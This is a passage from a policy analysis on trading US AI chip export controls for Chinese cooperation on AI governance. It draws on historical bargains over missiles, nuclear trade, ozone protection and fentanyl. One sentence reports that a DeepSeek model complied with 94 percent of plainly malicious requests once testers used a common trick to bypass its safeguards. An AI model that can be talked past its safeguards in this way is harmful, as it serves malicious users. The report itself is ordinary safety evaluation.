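The satellite trade also gave China some of the knowledge the United States was trying to control. China launched the American satellites on its own rockets, and three launches failed, in 1992, 1995 and 1996. Engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped to find out why. A House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that the two companies had passed on design information without the required licences. The committee judged that their advice on the nose cone and the guidance system had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could help future missiles. Both companies denied breaking the law.

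The Senate Intelligence Committee was more cautious. It found no evidence that American technology had gone into the long-range missiles China had already deployed, and thought help from other countries was probably more important. But it agreed that the information could improve later missiles. China's reward for limiting its missile exports therefore probably helped it build somewhat better missiles.

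This leak resulted accidentally from failed launches, whereas advanced chips would strengthen Chinese AI directly. The satellite case also shows how Congress may react. In March 1999 it moved satellites back to the list of military goods, which made them harder to export and to offer in any later bargain.

### Thirteen years before nuclear trade

In July 1985 the United States and China signed an agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear reactors and fuel to China. China refused to let the IAEA monitor these supplies but accepted exchanges of information and visits by American officials. Its assurances about its own nuclear exports were largely oral. Representative Edward Markey, who opposed the agreement, said the American negotiator had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy and that Chinese officials had reportedly nodded.

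Congress allowed the agreement but required the president to certify that the arrangements for checking peaceful use were adequate and that China had given more information about its export policy. No president did so for twelve years. Chinese technicians were reportedly working on Pakistan's weapons programme. After Tiananmen, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and also required China to give clear assurances that it was not helping any country acquire a nuclear weapon.

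Beijing met the conditions in stages:

1. In March 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
2. In May 1996 it promised not to help nuclear facilities that the IAEA does not monitor. A Chinese state company had recently sold Pakistan 5,000 magnets for uranium centrifuges, and Washington decided against sanctions after receiving this promise.
3. In September 1997 it issued rules on nuclear exports.
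4. In October 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, and promised in a confidential letter not to begin new nuclear projects in Iran.

President Clinton received President Jiang Zemin in Washington on 29 October 1997 and certified the agreement the following January. Nuclear trade became possible in March 1998. China took several steps just before the summit, which suggests that the agreement influenced Beijing, though Beijing also stood to gain from better relations with Washington. In 2002, China published its missile rules two months before another summit. Chinese officials seem to have timed such decisions for when an American president could give them something in return.

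The promise about Iran held well for large projects. China had already suspended the sale of two power reactors, and in 1997 it cancelled a uranium conversion plant, though Iran later built the plant itself using Chinese designs. The Congressional Research Service's review of public intelligence reports from 1997 to 2011 found no nuclear cooperation between the two countries. Its separate report on Chinese proliferation is less favourable. In 2003 CIA director George Tenet warned that Chinese firms might be "backing away" from the promise, and in 2007 a company in Dalian supplied special steel and other sensitive materials. The two accounts are compatible if "cooperation" covers government projects but not sales by individual firms.

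China was less restrained in Pakistan. In May 2004, shortly before the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided whether to admit it, China signed a contract for a second Pakistani power reactor. The group forbids such sales to countries that do not put all their nuclear sites under IAEA inspection, but it exempted existing contracts. China later agreed to build more reactors and said that a 2003 agreement already covered two of them, which the United States disputed. An AI agreement that exempted existing clusters or contracts would encourage the same tactics, so it would need a public list of everything exempt on the day of signing.

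The United States also delivered its side of the bargain slowly, so it had years in which it could stop if China broke its word. US companies had lobbied for access to a market worth up to $50 billion, but officials licensed exports case by case. By April 2000 the Department of Energy was holding up 16 applications because China would not give a general promise not to pass the technology on. The two governments settled most of that dispute in 2003, and Westinghouse signed a contract in 2007 to supply four reactors for about $8 billion.

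Westinghouse also agreed to transfer its reactor technology so that Chinese firms could eventually build the reactors themselves. By 2015 China had developed a larger version and planned to export it. The first American reactors gave Washington some continuing influence because China needed American parts and services, but each stage of technology transfer reduced that influence. Selling China chipmaking machines would reduce American influence in much the same way.

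### Paying to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and insulating foam. China initially stayed out. It was expanding its refrigerator industry, and rich countries had caused most of the damage.

In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in London and set up the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay to switch to safer chemicals. They gave it $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if other countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. The London Amendment also contained stricter rules on trade with non-members and provisions on technology transfer, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. China joined both the protocol and the amendment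 on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

The trade restrictions put countries that stayed out at an economic disadvantage. Members could not buy the listed chemicals from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. An annex to the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, so that members could block those imports too. An official note from the early 1990s by the Global Atmosphere Division describes an exemption for non-members that proved they were fully complying. The restrictions therefore targeted a country's conduct more than its refusal to sign.

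An example with invented numbers shows how the fund and the trade ban worked together. Suppose that changing its factories would cost a country 10 and that exclusion from trade would cost it 6. The ban alone would fail, because staying out is cheaper. Without the ban, the fund would have to pay the full 10, but with it, any payment above 4 is enough. The ban becomes more effective as more countries join, because fewer trading partners remain outside.

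The chip controls already penalize China, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban penalized countries that stayed out. In the proposed trade, easing the controls would also be the reward for joining, since Washington has no separate fund to offer. The ozone treaty's members could pay countries that joined while keeping the ban in place for outsiders, but Washington would have to give up part of its penalty each time it rewarded China.

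The ozone fund also paid for equipment that reduced the need to cheat, since a factory with new machines for a substitute chemical has less reason to keep using CFCs. Advanced chips would instead increase the incentive to cheat. Technical help with testing models or securing data centres would be closer to what the fund provided, though Beijing would probably value it much less than chips.

### How foreign stations caught the CFC-11 emissions

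In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million in instalments to close its CFC factories by 2010. China, the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting substances, met that deadline. But in 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling much more slowly since about 2012. Someone was producing the chemical without any government reporting it.

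Investigators from a non-governmental organisation found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 percent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and shut illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to about their level before the increase.

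This is an encouraging example of verification, because the stations needed no permission from Beijing and the Chinese government acted on the findings. But the first firm public evidence came about six years after the increase began. In the earlier example of a state that collects payments while cheating, six periods of undetected cheating would raise the required discount factor from 2/3 to about 0.93. The extra production also began after the instalments for closing CFC factories had ended, which is when the theory of repeated exchange predicts cheating. However, private firms seem to have been responsible, and China was still receiving money to phase out other chemicals, so the timing may be a coincidence.

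Air samples cannot reveal a secret training run, so an agency monitoring AI would have to rely on less direct signs, such as electricity use.

Joining also did not commit China to every later limit. China accepted the 1992 amendment only in 2003, and the 1997 and 1999 amendments only in 2010. An AI agency would need to update its limits more often, because the models and chips that mattered at signing would soon be out of date.

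### A police laboratory for help against fentanyl

China suspended cooperation with the United States against illegal drugs in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Washington wanted the cooperation to resume because Chinese companies sold many of the chemicals that Mexican gangs turned into fentanyl. Beijing objected to a 2020 decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security to put the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science on the Entity List over alleged abuses against Uyghurs. China's ambassador called it "shocking" that Washington would penalise an institute he considered essential to fentanyl control, according to FBC News' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023).

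Washington removed the institute from its export blacklist on 16 November 2023, a day after Biden met Xi (Caixin, *U.S. Removes China Security Ministry Institute From Export Blacklist*, 2023). *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023) reports that the two governments were then negotiating a joint working group. A State Department spokesman called the listing a barrier to cooperation, and Beijing warned its companies about selling fentanyl ingredients (South China Morning Post, *US-China relations*). Of the four bargains, this is the only one in which Washington's concession was to ease a rule of the same kind as today's chip controls.

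The legal text does not record an exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) mentions neither fentanyl nor any condition. It explains that a committee of several departments can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so Washington can restore such a listing more easily than lift it.

The working group first met in January 2024. That September, China began to control three fentanyl ingredients, though the UN's drug commission had voted for international controls on the same three in March 2022. Part of what Washington got in exchange was therefore something China was already supposed to do. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, but they had started to fall before the November 2023 deal, and treatment and changes in the drug supply also contributed.

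The bargain did not settle the dispute for long. Several Republican senators had immediately demanded that the government relist the institute, according to the Office of Senator Hagerty's *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab*. One of them, JD Vance, became vice-president in January 2025. In the following two months President Trump imposed tariffs of 20 percent on Chinese goods, saying that China had done too little about fentanyl. He halved them after the Busan meeting in return for new Chinese promises. Each government won concessions by offering to undo its own earlier actions, China by resuming cooperation it had suspended and the United States by easing penalties it had imposed.

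### Clear promises and large payments

| Bargain | Size of the payment | Clarity of the promise | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports | Large for satellite makers and China's launch industry | Poor in 1992, much better by 2002 | Hard, and Washington was reluctant to declare a breach |
| Nuclear trade | Potentially tens of billions of dollars, but slow to arrive | Good on new projects in Iran, poor on old contracts in Pakistan | Easy for reactors, hard for small parts |
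| Ozone | Hundreds of millions of dollars, plus freedom to trade | Very good, with named chemicals and dates | Good, but slow |
| Fentanyl | Small | Poor, with no public target | Easy for new Chinese rules, hard for shipments |

China's compliance was more closely related to the clarity of its promises than to how much it received in return. It cancelled large nuclear projects in Iran and closed its CFC factories, but it used gaps in its early missile promises and in the rules on reactors for Pakistan. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the ozone promise was unusually easy to keep because substitutes for CFCs existed. Still, Washington would have reason to prefer a promise to declare every cluster above a stated number of chips over a broader promise of "responsible" AI development.

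None of the four bargains required China to limit its own strategic power at home. Under the missile and nuclear promises, it gave up sales and some influence in Pakistan and Iran, but none of its own weapons. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) notes that China has remained reluctant to join American and Russian agreements that limit strategic forces, even as its own strategic capabilities have advanced. The ozone bargain did restrict Chinese factories, but military leaders did not expect CFCs to decide a future war.

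These precedents therefore provide little evidence about whether any quantity of chips would persuade Beijing to accept a cap on training. China did accept limits and inspectors at home under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it needed no inducement to join. The bargains are more relevant to lesser requests, such as rules on what Chinese companies may export, reports on civilian clusters, and visits to sites that use American equipment. The closest match for such visits is the nuclear agreement, under which Beijing admitted American officials but not the IAEA.

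## Deciding whether to hold, tighten or sell

Washington could leave its chip controls as they are, tighten them, or sell relief from them, and the choice depends partly on what it thinks the controls are for. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, compared possible replacements for the AI Diffusion Rule that served different aims. These were to keep chips from a rival (control), to sell them widely so that American companies earn more and other countries build on American technology (promotion), and to give or withhold them to get something in return (leverage). Carnegie warned that American companies would lose major markets under too much control, while smuggling would continue under too little. It recommended using chips as leverage with swing states and doing more to stop smuggling to China.

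A trade for an AI agency would use chips as leverage with China itself. Opponents of such a trade often call the controls leverage too, but they mean that the controls preserve an American lead, which strengthens Washington in every negotiation for as long as the controls stay in place.

### Tighten first and negotiate later

McGuire makes the fullest case for this view, and his argument runs as follows:

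1. China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.
2. Tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24.
3. A China that far behind would see American AI as a grave danger, and would want a treaty that limited it even modestly.
4. China would then keep its side of the treaty, because superior American AI would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

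He would therefore close every loophole in the controls and hold talks only on safety, with export controls off the agenda. He rejects loosening the controls because American security would then depend on China's goodwill. If the US waited for an AI disaster to change minds in Beijing, its security would depend on the disaster being bad enough to do so.

In McGuire's plan, China never gets the chips. A treaty would instead give China limits on American AI, so the plan works only if Washington is eventually willing to accept some.

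Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China have the best prospects when that lead is large. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier told ChinaTalk that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because he worries about a race between equals.

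The paper's safety evidence supports this argument less than it seems to. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. A US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but not that a close race is the reason. They may cut corners because they are behind, in which case a wider gap would make them more careless.

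Anthropic also has a commercial stake. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and it recommends policies that would deprive their developers of chips and promote American AI abroad. But it has also turned away some business. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that it refuses customers anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by people or companies based in China or other restricted regions. Neither fact shows whether Anthropic's argument is right, but readers should give more weight to the parts that outsiders can check.

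Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applies the same reasoning to the present, saying that China is willing to talk about AI because the United States leads. Official talks resumed after Anthropic announced Mythos, which gives his claim some support. But the United States also led in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved nothing, and its lead has so far persuaded China to attend meetings but not to accept inspections.

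The best reply to the tighten-first argument is that tighter controls may not produce a big enough lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares two American policies. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Under a transactional policy, it lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Rhodium estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

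| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If each doubling of the ratio adds roughly 3.3 months to the American lead, as estimated earlier, strict enforcement would add nearly six months in the first case and about two and a half in the second. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027, which would add about three months. All of these gains are well short of the ten months or more that McGuire hopes for, so most of the remaining gain would have to come from stopping distillation.

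### Sell for money, or for a safety pact

People who want to sell chips to China want different things in return. Jensen Huang argues for promoting sales, on the view that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Rhodium describes this as a bet that dependence will turn into strategic leverage. The bet looks doubtful now that Beijing has rationed the H20 and H200, since a government that limits purchases of American chips is unlikely to let its country become dependent on them.

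Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, would trade the controls for a safety pact. He supported them in January 2023 but now thinks they have failed. He told The Wire China that they were "an act of aggression" and that loosening them in exchange for a non-proliferation agreement would be "a trade worth considering". He would not give them up unilaterally, and he is far from certain that China would agree.

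Mallaby's case depends on separating the danger that China might use powerful AI against the United States from the danger that criminals and terrorists might use it against everyone. During the Cold War, deterrence dealt with the Soviet Union and a separate non-proliferation system dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons. In his view, the chip controls address only the danger from China, and not very well, since Chinese models are just six months behind. Chinese companies also publish powerful models that anyone can download, strip of safeguards and keep. Washington cannot stop this alone. But if it and Beijing agreed to review models before release and prevent the weights of dangerous ones from being published, other countries would have to follow, because none has a complete AI industry of its own.

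McGuire answered him on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He argued that no government wants terrorists to design a biological weapon with AI, so China has its own reasons to prevent it and Washington need not offer concessions. He also expects the controls to hurt China more over time, because each new generation of models needs more chips. He said the Biden administration had considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea as far riskier than a large American lead.

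Mallaby's position is also in tension with itself, because if the controls hardly slow China down, relief from them may not be worth much to Beijing. He could answer that the controls have been expensive and disruptive for Chinese companies without making the United States much safer. Relief would then be a nearly ideal concession, worth more to China than to the United States. But this argument works only if the same item is valuable to China and safe for the United States to give up, and the items that would help China most, such as chipmaking machines, are also the ones most likely to affect American security.

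In a debate with Mallaby, law professor Jack Goldsmith raised another objection, that negotiators would struggle to define what they were banning. A nuclear weapon looks different from a power station, but the same AI model can find software flaws for repair or for attack. This is a serious problem for rules about use, but a less serious one for an agency that counts chips or checks whether a company has published a model's weights.

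### Hold, and keep chips out of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander, like Sheehan, favor modest technical talks that leave the controls off the agenda. McGuire wants the same agenda, but with maximum pressure on Beijing outside the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander believe both governments will take precautions in their own interest, while McGuire thinks Beijing will not take precautions seriously until it is much further behind.

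Beijing's recent policy on open models supports their view. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, because it fears attacks on its own networks. Washington would be foolish to trade chip controls for a restriction that Beijing was about to adopt anyway. Mallaby's partial answer is that China might restrict a dangerous model at home but still allow companies to publish it abroad, where it would mainly threaten Western networks. An agreement would have to cover publication abroad as well.

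Critics of this approach doubt that talks can stay separate from outside events. Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, describes how controls on a narrow set of technologies spread to much of the chip industry, and how China's restrictions on minerals then gave each country leverage over the other. He wants clearer definitions and limits that adapt as the industry changes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and argues that the American approach has set back work on a global framework for AI safety. In 2026, China continued talks on AI days after Washington restricted rented compute, which counts somewhat against both arguments. But those talks demanded little of China, and resentment may matter more when it is asked to accept inspectors.

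Holding the controls steady is also harder than it sounds. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts a "freeze-in-place" policy, which fixes the performance of chips that China may buy, with a "sliding scale", which raises the limit as American chips improve. A fixed limit gets tighter every year without any new rule, because American chips keep improving. If Washington instead raises the limit to keep China the same distance behind, Beijing gets better chips without giving anything in return.

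When Trump approved H200 sales, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested a middle course in which Washington would limit the number of chips sold and use each shipment as leverage. It argued that selling millions of chips could upend the AI race, but that this approach would have far less dramatic effects. As a model, it cited the administration's sales to the Middle East, where a big announcement preceded a trickle of exports. Because shipped chips cannot be taken back, limiting sales now preserves the option of a later trade. The risk is that policy drifts, and Rhodium thinks the most likely American policy is a muddle between strictness and dealmaking, during which Beijing continues to build its own industry.

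### How Beijing describes the American debate

In September 2026, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking machines and to crack down on remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (The Korea Times, 2026, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*). The state-run *Global Times* said Amodei's essay was full of provisions to contain China.

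Chinese analysts doubted that American companies were sincere about slowing AI development. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants only the others to do so. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a story that protects investors' interests. Both spoke to the *Global Times*, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated their remarks in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), so the Chinese and Russian governments were both willing to publicise these views. Beijing can use such arguments to present a treaty to its public as a trap.

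Chen Yixin, a senior security official, wrote that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system and critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. McGuire could cite the warning as evidence that Beijing already fears the American lead. But Chen seems to treat the lead and the controls as parts of the same threat, which gives China as much reason to catch up as to negotiate.

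Private conversations give a more mixed picture. Mallaby had about 30 conversations about AI during eight days in China, and people often brought up safety before he did. The head of one Chinese AI company told him the company might not be able to keep publishing its models much longer. But his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything but accelerating. Mallaby met mostly academics and executives, who do not decide whether China signs a treaty.

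### Would a wider gap make China sign or race?

A wider gap gives China more to fear from American AI and less hope of catching up, and these push in different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying behind costs China 30 today. Racing costs it 5 in effort and has a 60 percent chance of closing the gap. The expected cost of racing is then:

0.4 × 30 + 5 = 17

China would lose 30 under a treaty that only froze the gap, so it would rather race. It would sign only if the treaty also limited American AI enough to reduce that loss by at least 13.

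Now suppose that tighter controls double China's loss from staying behind to 60 and cut its chance of catching up to 20 percent. Its expected loss from racing would be 0.8 × 60 + 5 = 53, so limits on American AI worth only 7 to China would be enough for a deal. McGuire predicts this outcome, in which a desperate China settles for modest American restraint.

But if Chinese leaders still believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning, perhaps because they trust Huawei to replace Nvidia, their expected loss from racing would be only 0.4 × 60 + 5 = 29. They would then demand limits worth 31, more than twice what would satisfy them today. Tightening helps only if it reduces Beijing's confidence that it can win, as well as making it more afraid of losing. Controls on chipmaking machines should therefore do more to bring about a treaty than controls on finished chips, which mainly give Chinese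 companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

Anthropic disputes that export controls drive China's push for self-sufficiency, and points out that Beijing launched its large chip programmes years before the controls. But that doesn't explain why Beijing has more recently turned away American chips that Chinese companies want.

Two cases from the nuclear age suggest that a weaker state that thinks it can catch up will try to do so before it accepts limits. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union was far behind and had every reason to be afraid, but it refused and tested its own bomb three years later. China had no bomb when it refused to join the 1963 test ban, and it tested one the following year. Advanced chips are harder to make than early nuclear weapons,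 and no other country would sell China the machines it lacks, so its chances of catching up may be worse this time. But that would make China more willing to accept limits only if its leaders believed it.

### Would the United States accept limits on itself?

The tighten-first plan ends with a treaty that limits American AI, at least modestly. McGuire's own reasoning would make that treaty hard to agree to. He said on the podcast that a larger lead over China is always better than a smaller one, however far ahead the United States is. An administration that believed this would have no reason to stop at 24 months and offer restraint, since every limit would give up some advantage.

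American politicians have given little sign that they would slow AI down. Trump called efforts to do so part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Sputnik, citing Reuters, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. If China fell two years behind, this objection would lose much of its force, but leaders might then ask why they should negotiate.

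Amodei, by contrast, expects that a secure lead would give democracies room to be careful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines among themselves and deny them to outsiders. The coalition would gradually admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. Like the ozone treaty, this plan would reward membership with access to technology, so even a strong supporter of the controls accepts that access could one day be offered in exchange for cooperation. But members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, and Beijing would probably regard that as a demand to change its political system. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Chinese officials who took this comparison seriously could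 well decide they must never fall that far behind. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that steps each country considers defensive will look like aggression to the other and feed the race.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether Washington needs a treaty before it limits its own companies. Chinese developers stay close behind American ones partly by distilling their models, copying proven techniques and buying training data that has become cheaper. If American laboratories held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait about as long to learn from it, and the American lead might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

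If ChinaTalk is right, Washington has less need of the agency to slow American companies safely, and should concede less on chip controls to get it. The agency would still be the only way to check on dangerous Chinese models. The argument also conflicts with part of the tighten-first plan, because China slows down with the United States only as long as it depends on American models. A successful crackdown on distillation would widen the American lead, but Chinese companies would then keep advancing at their own pace whenever American companies paused.

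### If the controls are losing value

A government that owns something with falling value usually has reason to sell it soon. In the earlier invented example, relief was worth 60 to China and joining the agency cost it 40. If the value of relief falls by a tenth each year, it drops below 40 in the fourth year:

60 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 39.4

If the value to China of relief from the export controls falls by a fifth each year, then after only two years even full relief will not be enough to bring China into AI governance. The trade would then fail even if the United States would lose almost nothing by lifting the controls.

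The deadline alone is no reason for Washington to accept whatever it can get today. China also knows about the deadline and may wait until it no longer needs relief. American chips and memory would win the largest concessions in the next two years, but that is also when they would strengthen China the most. An early deal makes sense only if the hardware's value to China falls faster than the harm it would do to the United States, or if Beijing accepts inspections soon enough for Washington to benefit before the deadline.

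The speed of AI progress could change this calculation. Rhodium describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If models could soon design their successors without human help, and the leading country then pulled decisively ahead, compute sold in 2027 might matter far more than anything sold in 2030. An agency that took ten years to build would also come too late. A sale would then be unwise unless it secured limits that took effect within months.

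Mallaby finds the idea of a sudden, decisive victory much too simple. Companies have to fit AI into their work, protect their data and persuade their customers, so a country that uses AI well might gain more than one whose models are a few months better. McGuire accepts this for a lead of a few months, but thinks that no advantage in using AI could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He also concedes that Chinese developers can learn from better American models, so their models would improve too as American AI advanced. If progress is gradual, selling a limited number of chips carries less risk, and inspectors have time to learn their job.

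### Can a threat do the work of an offer?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib want Washington to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. China could avoid the throttling by agreeing, whereas McGuire would tighten the controls whatever China did and refuse to discuss them.

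If a threat works, Washington gives up nothing, and China has no extra chips to keep if the agreement later collapses. A threat could also reduce the relief Washington has to offer. Suppose China would lose 40 by joining the agency and 25 under new controls. The threat alone would fail. But if Washington also offers relief worth 15, China loses no more by joining than by refusing. In the earlier example, that is a quarter of full relief, instead of the two-thirds needed without a threat.

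For a threat of tighter controls to work as a bargaining tool, it has to come with a condition that China can meet. NATO's 1979 decision on missiles in Europe set such a condition for the Soviet Union. The remote access rule of November 2026 came with no condition and took effect three days after BIS issued it, so Beijing had no time to bargain. Washington could still announce what would make it ease the rule. It could also threaten further steps, such as withdrawing the H200 licences or penalising companies that distil American models.

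China can also threaten the United States. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Washington has to be careful now that China can restrict rare earths, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. If China restricted these exports, the United States might lose more than it gained from the controls. The uneasy truce over minerals expires in January 2027, which makes a new American threat especially risky before then.

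A threat is also better suited to getting a signature than to keeping an agency running. Inspectors depend on the host government for visas, access and honest records over many years. A government that joined under pressure could make their work difficult without openly breaking the treaty, and Washington would have to renew the threat each time. China also has good reason to distrust American promises not to tighten export controls after it joins. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that a slowdown now would cap Chinese AI just as the country's cheap and plentiful electricity starts to matter. An offer that let China keep growing under equal limits might answer that objection, but a threat would not.

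### Which beliefs favour which choice

The table below compares the policies by whether each could lead to a working AI agency without seriously harming American security. "Verification works" means inspectors could find large undeclared training runs in time to respond.

| American lead | Speed of AI progress | Verification | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls could stretch it to 18 months or more, and Washington would then limit its own AI | Gradual | Works | Tighten, and state which American limits China could get in return | China has little hope of catching up and something to gain by signing |
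| Controls could stretch it to 18 months or more, but Washington would refuse any limits | Either | Either | Tighten for security alone | China would have no reason to join, so the controls would serve only as control |
| It stays at several months whatever Washington does | Gradual | Works | Sell limited relief in exchange for inspections | The chips change the balance little, and there is time to respond to cheating |
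| It stays at several months whatever Washington does | Gradual | Does not work yet | Hold, keep chips out of the talks, and develop inspection methods together | Washington could not tell whether it was getting what it paid for |
| It will shrink within a few years as China makes its own chips | Gradual | Works | Sell early, but only for inspections that start at once | Relief will soon be worth too little to bring China in |
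| A small lead could soon become decisive | Fast | Works | Hold, and combine a conditional threat with an offer of equal limits | Both sides have an urgent reason to agree, but extra chips could decide the race |
| A small lead could soon become decisive | Fast | Does not work | Tighten, and slow American companies only as far as the lead allows | China could use the chips for a secret run that no one would find in time |

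## Choosing the concession and ordering the exchange

If Washington decides to trade, it needs a concession that China wants, that does little harm to American security, and that it can take back if China breaks the agreement. No export-control concession clearly meets all three conditions. Tariff cuts come closest, but the two governments already trade them for other things. The ratings below are rough judgements that assume China would receive a moderate amount of each item.

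| Concession | Value to China | Risk to the United States | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new controls | High while Beijing fears more of them | Low at first, but loopholes stay open | Very easy, which makes the promise hard to trust |
| Rented access to chips abroad | High since November 2026 | Moderate, because China keeps the models it trains | Easy |
| Older chips, such as the H200 | Moderate, since Beijing limits purchases | Moderate | Washington can stop only future shipments |
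| Current chips, such as the B300 | High | High | Washington can stop only future shipments |
| High-bandwidth memory | Very high until about 2028 | High, because Huawei could make far more chips | Washington can stop only future deliveries, and stockpiles soften the blow |
| Chipmaking machines | Very high in the long run | Very high and lasting | Almost impossible, though suppliers can stop servicing them |
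| Entity List removals | Depends on the organisation | Depends on the organisation | Easy |
| Tariff cuts | High | Low, as far as AI is concerned | Easy |
| Limited access to US models | Moderate, mainly for cyber defence | Moderate, because of distillation | Immediate, but China keeps what it has learned |
| Shared safety research | Low | Low if the two sides choose subjects carefully | Impossible, but seldom necessary |
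| US limits on its own AI | High if China can check them | High if China cheats | Quick, but lost time does not come back |

### Comparing the offers

A promise of no new controls is probably the smallest concession Washington could offer. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping the spiral of additional controls is very important for China. The promise would give China no hardware, but it would prevent Washington from closing loopholes. If Washington had agreed to a freeze in January 2026, it could not have restricted rented chips in November. A freeze would therefore need an exception for smuggling and evasion, and Beijing would worry about how broadly Washington would interpret that exception.

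Beijing would also have to believe the promise would survive arguments inside the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for the November rule for months over other advisers' resistance and succeeded only hours before he left for Asia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

Washington's restrictions on rented access made it a more valuable concession. The Institute for Progress had expected renting to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If Washington enforces its rules against both, licensed renting may be the quickest way for Chinese companies to replace the lost compute.

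Finished chips are a less promising offer. The Bureau of Industry and Security already reviews H200 applications case by case, so Washington could approve more without changing a rule, but Beijing has been limiting purchases. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump told Fox News the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced. That gives China less reason to accept inspections in exchange for these newer chips, since it may get them by waiting.

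Rhodium Group points out that if Washington allows better chips whenever Huawei catches up with the current limit, Beijing gains an extra reason to support its own chipmakers, because their progress leads Washington to relax the controls further. The United States could avoid rewarding China for becoming independent of American chips by linking each increase in the limit to a verified step in the agreement instead of to Huawei's latest product.

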